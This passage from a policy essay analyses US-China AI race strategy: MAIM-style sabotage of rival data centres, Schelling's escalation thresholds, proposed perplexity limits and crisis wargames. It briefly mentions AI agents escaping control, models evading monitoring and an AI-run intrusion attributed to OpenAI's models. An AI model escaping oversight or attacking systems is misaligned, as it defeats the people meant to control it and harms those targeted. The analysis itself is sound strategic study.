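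Abecassis also draws on the tabletop exercises Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other, which slowed both down, but he had yet to see even unrestricted cyber attacks or physical strikes halt AI development. He warns that this is a small sample. The exercises are still useful because the teams carried out the sabotage in play rather than just recommending it to a president.

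If denial is too weak, a government might threaten to attack other things its rival values. That would be a return to deterrence by punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

RAND researchers, including Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, raised the related objection that a government loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well take the chance of continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that kept going, because the threat could steer the rival towards safer methods, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal how determined it was. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes MAIM a way of slowing and managing a race rather than preventing one. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

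In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the biggest data centres are hard to hide underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr may have a different aim in mind from Hendrycks and Khoja. Destroying a few data centres could buy time, but ending a national programme might well require hundreds of strikes.

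Another objection is that neither side may know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible errors: missing a real breakthrough and sabotaging a project that posed no threat. Players in Two Moonshots couldn't tell how close China was to AGI, so they could easily have made either error. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia.

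Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government could attack without a theory to justify it. But if both governments announced that they would sabotage threatening projects, each would have more reason to blame the other for an unexplained fault and to prepare its own attacks.

### Should data centres be easy to attack?

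Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In the Cold War, the two sides protected their weapons while their cities remained exposed. Neither could win by striking first, and a government could wait in a crisis because it could still retaliate the next day. Under MAIM, the AI projects have to remain exposed. A government that waits may lose its chance to sabotage a rival's project because the rival has protected its data centres or already has superintelligence.

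Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM relies on preemption and so needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. They are right that sabotage ruins a training run whether or not the attacker is known. But their comparison to American action against Iran's nuclear programme leaves out the main reason for caution, which is that the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to respond.

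The disagreement leads to opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities, and to exchange promises with China not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller also favour making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

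*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Someone who shares Mazarr's view could answer that an attack with little chance of success isn't worth launching. Both arguments could be right about different periods. Fully protected data centres might discourage an attack, but a rival that saw them being built might decide to strike before they were finished.

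Even complete protection would only make a strike less likely to work, without reducing what the rival stood to lose by doing nothing. Mazarr expects that loss to be manageable because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country gains control of everything. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI-run research to produce a sudden leap. Wildeford, who also criticizes MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, has pointed out with a co-author that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a leap could make those months decisive.

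China's leaders may see less at stake than either side of this debate assumes. Mueller suggests they might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to steal what they can and try to put it to better use. In that case, China would expect to lose little by waiting and would have little reason to attack.

### A danger to both sides

An AI that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals, so both sides have something to fear. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models this with game theory. The model starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Adding decisive weapons or preemptive strikes worsens the dilemma, but adding risks that grow for everyone, such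 as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

A government could usually avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, but it can't avoid an uncontrolled AI just by stopping its own project, because its rival may build one anyway. Suppose victory in the race is worth 100 and has a 50 percent chance, while an uncontrolled AI would mean a loss of 200 for everyone and has a 30 percent chance. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 60, so a government that could remove the danger by stopping should stop. If its rival will carry on regardless, the government faces much of that loss either way and may as well try to win.

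Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI can even be a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that handing AI research over to AI would alarm a country's allies, since a loss of control would threaten them too. In the inequality, this risk raises the expected loss from leaving the rival alone. It therefore encourages restraint mainly when both governments can stop and each can check that the other has.

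The AI exercises support this only in part. Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China, but only after learning that AI agents were already loose. In Intelligence Rising, where the danger still lay ahead, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI chose to delay for safety reasons. Rivals may be more likely to cooperate after an AI accident than to act to prevent one.

### Restraint without fear of retaliation

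Players in the Cold War games also showed restraint for reasons other than mutual vulnerability. In SIGMA I-64, the American players didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none, and the recorded reason was that it was impractical. The leader in an AI race might similarly decide that attacking a disarmed rival wouldn't achieve anything.

But North Vietnam was never going to dominate the United States, so the American players had much less to lose by holding back than a government would if it believed its rival was about to gain superintelligence. A data centre also looks like a far more useful target than anything in North Vietnam did.

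A government might still hold back if it shared Abecassis's view that sabotage only causes delays. In that case, the weakness of sabotage would help keep the peace even though it undermined MAIM as a deterrent. But SIGMA I-64 gives some reason to doubt that officials would be so practical, because the same players who saw no use for nuclear weapons kept escalating a conventional bombing campaign that wasn't working.

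## Gradual pressure and visible thresholds in an AI crisis

A government that doubted sabotage could stop a rival's AI programme might still use it as pressure, starting small and escalating until the rival gave way. The Blue team used bombing this way in SIGMA I-64 and ended up with no good place to stop. An AI crisis would be safer if it had stopping points that both sides could recognise, even without discussing them.

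### Why some limits hold without an agreement

Schelling explained such limits in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes. His main example is the Korean War. The United States didn't bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and the other side left American bases in Japan alone. Nobody had negotiated these limits, and both armies fought as hard as they could within them. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that Chinese planes from Manchuria even touched down briefly at North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that the raids would count as coming from North Korea.

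When two enemies both want to keep a war limited but can't talk freely, each has to pick a limit that it expects the other to pick too. "No gas" is a better limit than "some gas" because "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Once each side expects the other to stop at the limit, it has a reason to stop there itself, since crossing it would free the other side to cross it too. The limit doesn't have to be fair or the most sensible one available.

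Schelling (1980) makes the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict* with an example of two people who must divide $100. There are 9,999 possible divisions to the nearest penny, so they would almost never choose the same one by chance. They can match if one division stands out. An equal split is the obvious one, but a note on a blackboard giving one of them $80 and the other $20 would also work if both had seen it and each expected the other to follow it.

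The line between conventional and nuclear weapons stands out because it is a difference in kind. By about 1960, the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than its largest conventional explosives, so explosive power can't explain the line. Dulles had called the line a "false distinction" in 1953 and wanted to break it down. Schelling's answer was that "everybody knows the difference". If everyone expects the first nuclear explosion to make a war far more dangerous, everyone has reason to avoid it. If the limit were instead ten nuclear weapons, or only airfields, people could ask why not eleven, or why not bridges.

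Schelling also thought that governments could wear such a line down. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which kills people while doing comparatively little damage to buildings, feared that leaders would be tempted to use it where they would never use other nuclear weapons. Such use would have meant that the line was no longer at "no nuclear weapons".

### From espionage to open attack

The table lists, in escalating order, the steps a government might take against a rival's AI programme. These steps cover much the same range as the methods proposed for MAIM.

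| Step | What the rival would notice | Would both sides recognise a line just before this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, such as copying a model | Often nothing | No, because governments spy on each other all the time |
| Secret sabotage of a model's training | A failed or disappointing model | No, because the same break-in can serve for copying or for damage |
| An open cyberattack that shuts down a data centre | An outage and a claim of responsibility | A weak one, between attacks a government denies and attacks it admits |
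| Physical sabotage by agents, such as arson | Damage with a disputed cause | A weak one, because software can also wreck machinery |
| A missile or air strike on a data centre | Explosions on its own territory | Yes |
| Attacks on power stations, ports or cities | Widespread damage and many deaths | A weak one for power stations, a clearer one for cities |

An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it. If Red finds Blue's hackers inside its network, it can't tell whether they came to read or to destroy, and Blue may not have decided yet. A limit of "some hacking" is as ambiguous as "some gas", and the two governments can't use "no hacking" as the limit because both began hacking long ago.

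A secret cyberattack becomes an open one when the attacker admits to it, though the damage may be no greater than before. Both governments would understand an admission. But the victim can also expose the attack by publishing the evidence, so the attacker doesn't fully control when this threshold is crossed.

Physical damage is a less clear limit than it seems, because Stuxnet damaged centrifuges using only software. A rule against bombs and missiles would be easier to recognise than a rule against physical damage. The nuclear threshold also depends on the type of weapon, regardless of how much it destroys.

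A strike on a data centre inside the rival's territory would also cross a national boundary. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling starts from that boundary when he asks which threats people believe. Nobody thought Churchill needed to recalculate whether Britain would fight on its own beaches, but Britain could have decided not to declare war over Poland. Like Britain's resolve to defend its beaches, Red's threat to retaliate for bombs on its own soil would be easy to believe. A threat to retaliate for a stolen model would be harder to believe, and a threat to retaliate for a strike on a Red company's data centre in a third country would fall somewhere in between.

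After a first strike, the two sides might try to attack only AI data centres. This limit would be hard to keep, because a data centre needs a power station, the power station needs fuel, and each looks almost as good a target as the last. Using nuclear weapons only on airfields has the same weakness.

### Which SIGMA failures would come back?

In the SIGMA games, Blue threatened Hanoi's factories to make it give up the war in the South, but Red cared more about the South than about the factories. Those stakes were at least separate, whereas in an AI crisis Blue would be threatening the same data centre it wants Red to give up. Red would gain little by complying, because it would be giving up the AI programme it was trying to protect.

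But attacking a data centre can also work without persuading anyone, because a wrecked data centre can't train a model. Wrecking a factory in North Vietnam did not stop guerrillas in the South. The problem of unequal stakes would therefore be worst when the damage is too small to delay the programme, as it is in the first stages of graduated pressure.

Small steps would be even easier to misread than they were in the games. Schelling wrote that a restrained conflict needs ways to tell a new initiative from "more of the same activity". Hanoi knew when it was being bombed, but Red might not be able to tell sabotage from ordinary faults. Suppose such faults interrupt Red's training three times in an average month, and Blue secretly causes one more interruption as a warning. If the faults are independent, Red would see four or more by chance in about 35 percent of months. Even if Blue raised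 the total to six, Red would see that many by chance about once a year. Blue could clear this up with a message, but Red would then know where to look for the intruders.

Pressure might also harden Red's resolve, as it did in the SIGMA games. Red could put the programme under military control, spread it over more sites and drop safety tests that slow it down. Sabotage might even persuade Red that the programme was worth more than it had thought. A leader in Beijing who had doubted the promise of AGI might conclude that the Americans would not risk a crisis without good reason to believe in it. American bombing gave Hanoi no comparable reason to place a higher value on South Vietnam.

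This last effect is a guess. No published exercise seems to have tested it, although two teams could do so fairly easily if Red started with doubts about its own programme.

### Work goes on while pressure builds

Graduated pressure requires Blue to wait for a response after each step, and Red's engineers can keep working while it waits.

Suppose Red needs *W* more months of work, Blue takes a step every *t* months, and each step costs Red *d* months of work. As long as *d* is smaller than *t*, Red finishes after

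*W* ÷ (1 − *d*/*t*) months

If Red needs 12 months of work and each step of pressure comes two months after the last and sets Red back one month, Red finishes in 24 months instead of 12. If each step sets Red back only half a month, it finishes in 16. Pressure stops the work completely only if each step sets Red back by at least as much as it can make up before the next one.

Pauses for negotiation also work against Blue. With the first set of numbers, Red does one and a half months' work in any three months under pressure. If Blue lifts the pressure for three months to talk, Red does three months' work, so it has a reason to prolong the talks. A pause would help Blue only if Red also stopped work and Blue could verify that it had.

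Hanoi also used the time between American steps to move troops south, but an AI programme might finish in that time, after which Blue's remaining steps could be worthless. This gives Blue a reason to skip the small steps and start with a large one. Some of RAND's Blue players had favoured large jumps because the adversary couldn't calculate the risk. In an AI crisis, a player could favour them simply because the programme might finish soon.

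The formula is less discouraging for a government that is ahead and wants to stay there, because its own work continues and halving a rival's speed may be enough. Gradual sabotage is therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to stopping a race. To use the formula, Blue must also know how much work Red has left, which the players in Two Moonshots could only guess.

### Can a number serve as a threshold?

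If no event in AI development is as conspicuous as a nuclear explosion, the parties could try to create a threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also published OpenAI's scores, although he recognised that they would show competitors where the company stood.

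Researchers measure perplexity by giving a model a text it hasn't seen and recording the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. If it gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or about 2.8. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually quote the logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss.

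overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's scores. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning.

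Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, limits on how far AI may exceed people could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

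A score limit such as 0.70 is simple, but a model at 0.70 does not necessarily differ in kind from one at 0.71. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

An arbitrary limit can still work. Schelling noted that a line of latitude can serve as a limit in war because, although it is only a line on a map, it is on everybody's map. A published limit of 0.70 might work like the note on the blackboard, but AI companies' scores per token aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models find a sentence equally hard to predict,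 with a total loss of 12, a model that splits it into 10 tokens scores 1.2 and one that splits it into 15 scores 0.8. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need to use the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage summarises these drawbacks in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

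The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan's figures make this hard to dispute:

| Model | Loss | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

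A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the same limit would also have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

Kaplan also objected that companies under a limit could shift their scores by changing how they set up training or format the test. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover and which may be more dangerous. But Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with "other measurements", so these objections apply mainly to a limit on perplexity alone.

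Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would describe a model better, but it would make a worse threshold because a company could be over the limit on one measure and under it on the others. A rival would then have to decide whether the company had crossed the threshold. Even the NATO allies in Schelling's game argued about which stage of a crisis they were in.

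Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, and that no choice of measures would solve this problem. A single limit can still work, because the parties only have to agree which side of it a model is on. The problem matters more for the series of limits OpenAI wants, since nobody could say whether the step from 0.75 to 0.70 was as large as the one before.

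Schelling's requirement that limits be simple applies to enemies who can't negotiate. Companies that can write a contract and admit inspectors could follow a complicated limit, much as governments follow complicated arms treaties. But inspection is difficult even between an American company and an American evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but Beijing would have to trust them without seeing the redacted evidence.

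Governments are further from an agreement than companies are. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), President Trump rejected such calls in early October while announcing a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. A limit that only American companies accept might slow them, but it wouldn't give Washington and Beijing a shared stopping place.

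An imperfect standard could be useful in a crisis because it would already exist. Schelling wrote that during the Second World War, the United States hadn't signed one of the conventions on the conduct of war but had no time to negotiate another, so it could accept that one or do without. For the same reason, two frightened governments might adopt a limit that some companies had drafted years earlier.

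A ban on AI research done without people would come closer to a difference in kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, include a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. How much research AI does is a matter of degree, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats it as something to track over time. "No research without people" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but violations would be much less visible, and a company could comply on paper by having one employee approve work that nobody understands.

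### Bombs and deaths as limits

An AI crisis would still have some visible thresholds, even if none of them concerned AI itself. Everybody would recognise that a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou had crossed one. Schelling thought the two superpowers' homelands were a widely accepted threshold, and the teams in Proud Prophet spared each other's heartlands even during a nuclear war. Officials probably wouldn't take an explosion on their territory less seriously because it hit computers.

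The first death would be another such line. A government can hide the theft of a model, but it would struggle to hide the deaths of twenty technicians, whose families would expect a response.

Schelling distinguished two reasons a government might respond when an enemy crosses a line: to recover what it has lost, or to punish the breach and discourage another. An attack that destroyed an important data centre at night without hurting anybody would give Red mainly the first reason, while an attack that killed the staff of an unimportant one would give Red the second. Blue would therefore struggle to predict Red's reaction from the amount of computing power destroyed.

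People can also die by accident, which makes death a less dependable limit than the use of missiles. If Blue's software cuts power to a data centre and a nearby hospital loses electricity, Blue may cross the line without deciding to. Red would then have to judge whether Blue had meant to kill anyone, using evidence that is hard to recover from a damaged control system.

Crossing one line doesn't have to remove every other limit. Some people in the Cold War believed that combat between American and Soviet soldiers would automatically mean general war, but Schelling saw no reason why their belief should make it true. His Berlin players fought such battles without using nuclear weapons. Governments also tend to reply in kind, as when they answer travel restrictions on their diplomats with similar restrictions. If Blue bombed a data centre, Red might bomb one in return, and both could recognise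 the matching response as a kind of restraint.

But nearly everything a government would want to do first, from stealing a model to ruining months of training, falls short of these lines. An AI crisis might therefore resemble the Korean War, with each side doing all the damage it could within a few conspicuous limits. In Korea, though, neither side feared that the other was about to finish a project that would make the limits irrelevant. If a government did fear this, and its sabotage was only slowing its rival down, it would have a growing reason to send bombers.

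## Time pressure and surprise in both kinds of exercise

A government that fears its rival is about to finish a decisive AI project may send bombers because it thinks it has no time to try anything else. Players in RAND's European exercises also felt rushed, but partly because the organisers gave them so little time to talk. Players in an AI exercise could likewise rush because of the imagined crisis or because of the session's timetable.

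### Three clocks

A crisis exercise involves three clocks. The players' clock measures how long they can talk before they must decide. The scenario clock measures how much time passes in the imagined world. The government's clock measures how long real officials would have to decide in the same situation.

In the invented Maren crisis, Blue talked for three to four hours, and Control then moved the calendar forward two days. A real government could have spent much of that time consulting specialists, telephoning Red and changing its orders as news came in.

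The time a government has to decide is the hardest to measure. Charles Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969) defines it as ending when the situation changes so much that officials face a different decision. In the Cuban missile crisis, that point was the day the missiles became ready to fire. Kennedy first met his advisers on a Tuesday and proclaimed the blockade a week later. Truman moved faster in June 1950, taking from Sunday evening to early Friday to commit ground troops to Korea.

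How much time officials believe they have also matters. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, studied 81 cases and found that policymakers' perceptions of urgency and surprise helped shape how they made decisions. Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, a review of more than 100 studies for the US Navy, report that people in a crisis feel time passing faster than it is and tend to feel pressed for a decision even when nobody has set a deadline.

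### What short sessions did to the Cold War players

The Central Front exercise lasted five mornings. Averch and Lavin concluded that its format exaggerated how narrowly the teams focused on one place, one moment and a few kinds of action. They blamed this partly on time pressure and partly on the size of the teams, which lacked expertise in many areas and had little incentive to try unfamiliar moves. Players probably also felt that slow or diffuse measures, such as a trade embargo that takes six months to hurt, would make no difference before the game ended.

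Leaders in real crises narrow their attention too, as Averch and Lavin acknowledged. But while Kennedy concentrated on Cuba, other American officials dealt with the border war between China and India. According to Hermann, India asked for weapons on 29 October 1962 and received the first shipments within a week. A team of five players has nobody else to handle a second problem. A game may therefore show fairly accurately what a president would neglect, but exaggerate how much the whole government would neglect.

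Short sessions also left the teams little time to explore each other's intentions, so mistaken first impressions tended to last. The South Flank exercise ran on alternate mornings, which eased the pressure by giving players time between sessions to do research and consult people.

However, the South Flank teams escalated in much the same way as the others. The new timetable gave the players more time, but Control still moved the scenario clock forward in jumps, and the teams still couldn't talk privately. Jones had also split Blue into political and military sections in the same exercise, so the effect of the extra time is hard to isolate. The extra time probably made the plans better informed, but there is no sign that it made the players more restrained.

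### Hermann's experiment

In the autumn of 1963, Charles Hermann ran a much more controlled simulation with 325 US Navy petty officers in California. Nobayashi (野林) describes the design in *国際危機研究の枠組*, a Japanese review of Hermann's book on the experiment. The officers played the governments of eight countries in eleven runs of seven periods each, and Hermann introduced the test situations towards the end. He defined a crisis as a situation that threatens important goals, leaves little time and comes as a surprise. He varied these three features to compare crises with other situations, and tracked the players' decisions through questionnaires, their messages and recordings of their discussions.

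He tested 26 hypotheses. The data confirmed thirteen, failed to confirm ten, and gave inconsistent answers on three. These are the results that bear most directly on haste:

| Compared with other situations, did a crisis make players… | Result |
|---|---|
| act with more hostility towards whoever had caused it? | Yes |
| take more exploratory steps towards whoever had caused it? | Yes |
| leave the decision to fewer people? | Yes |
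| feel less sure that their decision would protect their goals? | Yes |
| search less for information about the situation? | Not confirmed |
| identify fewer possible responses? | Inconsistent |

The second result is surprising because in RAND's exercises Blue stopped testing Red's intentions just before its large jumps. Margaret Hermann's analysis of eleven runs of the same type of simulation suggests a reason. Shapiro and Gilbert report that short time and high threat made her players more anxious and hostile, and that those who felt this way wrote more messages to other players and held more conferences with them. RAND's players, however, had to send everything through Control. Time pressure may therefore lead players to stop testing each other's intentions mainly when such testing is already difficult.

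Shapiro and Gilbert describe an analysis in which Charles Hermann separated the effects of threat, time and surprise. Players considered more alternatives when time was short and the threat was high, while groups with more time used it for other parts of the decision. This conflicts with the common belief that people under more time pressure consider fewer alternatives, which Shapiro and Gilbert list among their well-supported findings. As most people would expect, groups that had anticipated a situation came up with more options than groups that were surprised by it.

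People with more options don't necessarily choose well among them. In a crisis, Hermann's players glossed over important differences between alternatives. In a laboratory study by Mackworth and Mackworth, people who had to make five times as many decisions in the same period made fifteen times as many errors, so their error rate per decision tripled. But laboratory tasks like this usually have a known correct answer, unlike a cabinet's decision about whether to bomb a data centre.

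In two experiments, groups running a simulated conflict took bigger risks the longer they played, whether the news they received was good or bad. A related experiment found that players saw less and less risk over five rounds, although the actual risk stayed the same. An organiser who replaces a two-hour AI exercise with a two-week one might get both more careful analysis and riskier decisions.

The simulation is better evidence on time pressure and surprise than the Pentagon's games, whose organisers didn't vary either one systematically. However, its participants were petty officers, not cabinet members, and it was far simpler than a real government.

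### Time in the AI exercises

An hour was too short for the five players on a North Flank team, though it gave them twelve minutes each. In a typical Day After AGI session, about thirteen people would each have less than five minutes per turn, even if the briefings took no time. These players get options that an imaginary staff has prepared, which saves some work. But a group that asks for drastic action after an hour may be reacting to the timetable as much as to the crisis.

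This makes the advice in Two Moonshots hard to interpret. Predd and colleagues found that the advice depended on how much time players thought the government had, and the more aggressive responses would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

Hermann would expect officials to bypass procedure in a crisis, but China's programme in the scenario had a twelve-month deadline. He classed the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin in June 1961 as a "deliberative" situation rather than a crisis, because it gave the West six months and officials had seen it coming. In a deliberative situation, many agencies join the argument and bargain hard over rival proposals. Twelve months is also more than three times as long as the American government took in 1947 to get from Britain's unexpected notice that it would stop aiding Greece to the Marshall Plan, which was about fifteen weeks.

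Because their own session was so short, the players may have acted as if the government had less time than it did. But Hermann's experiment suggests that they might have done so even in a longer session. According to Nobayashi, a high threat combined with either surprise or short time was enough to make decision-making very different from that in other situations. Unexpected news of a Chinese crash programme could therefore put a cabinet into something like crisis mode even with a year still to go.

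The players may also have been right to hurry, because some measures take most of a year to work. RAND could test how much the timetable matters by giving every group the same briefing but allowing some two hours and others several mornings.

Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations in the European exercises were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. The finding is plausible, since criminals were already using the AI model, and Washington and Moscow had needed about six months to agree on something as simple as a hotline. But nobody played a foreign government that might have agreed quickly, and the exercises had no later turn in which a slow negotiation could succeed. RAND's players in the 1960s neglected slow measures for a similar reason.

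### Are AI crises faster?

An AI crisis would not necessarily leave less time to decide than a Cold War crisis did. A president warned of a missile attack would have had only minutes to decide before the missiles landed. An AI development race might last for months or years.

A cyberattack run by AI agents could unfold in minutes, but a government doesn't always have to respond that fast. If the attack is over, waiting a few days may do little harm and bring better evidence. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. A victim that had retaliated on the second day might have hit the wrong target. Officials do have to hurry if the attack is still spreading or they expect another one. In the first few minutes, they can do little except rely on decisions they made beforehand, such as which networks will disconnect automatically.

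In Hermann's experiment, a crisis made players more likely to act if they thought the other side had caused it deliberately. The experiment did not confirm the hypothesis that players would be less likely to act if they thought the crisis was an accident. A government may therefore still respond to a crisis that it correctly identifies as accidental.

In a race, how long a government has to decide depends on what it wants to do. Suppose Red needs twelve months to finish its project, Blue learns of it after four, and Blue takes another two to check the report. Six months remain. If negotiating a halt with inspections would take six months, Blue must start at once, but if preparing an air strike takes two weeks, Blue can put off that decision for five and a half months.

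The same race can therefore leave too little time for diplomacy but enough for bombing. A government that spends three months arguing loses its peaceful options first and still has military ones. This is also a reason to take the European participants' complaint seriously, despite the weaknesses of their exercise.

Blue's bigger difficulty was that, like the players in Two Moonshots, it could only guess how long Red needed. The remaining time could also shrink suddenly if AI begins to do most of the research. A government might then rush because it could have little time left, even if it later turned out to have had a year.

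### Preparing for a surprise

Surprise is difficult to reproduce in any exercise. RAND's Blue teams made several moves mainly to shock Red, but Averch and Lavin found the effect of such moves hard to evaluate. They doubted that any amount of imagination could reproduce the role of real-life surprise. The AI exercises have an additional problem, because anyone who accepts an invitation to a "Day After AGI" session knows roughly what is coming. Since Hermann's players found more options when they had anticipated a situation, these sessions may make officials look more resourceful than they would be in a real crisis.

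This is an advantage for training, because an official who has already played through an attack by AI agents will be less surprised by a real one. Hermann's example of successful anticipation is the Berlin blockade of 1948. General Lucius Clay had suggested an airlift by early April, so when Soviet forces began stopping traffic on 24 June, he could call for one to start the next day.

But a prepared response also depends on assumptions made before the crisis. In May 1960 an American U-2 spy plane disappeared over the Soviet Union. Officials had prepared a cover story about a research flight that had gone off course, and they released it quickly because it would look less credible if they waited for Soviet accusations. They had assumed that the Soviets would find no substantial evidence of the plane's mission. They repeated the story after Moscow announced that it had shot down a spy plane,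 and then the Soviets revealed that they had the pilot.

A plan for responding to an AI attack could fail in the same way. If planners assume that only a government could carry out such an attack, officials may accuse China within an hour and spend the next week defending the accusation, when the real source is a test that an American company has lost control of.
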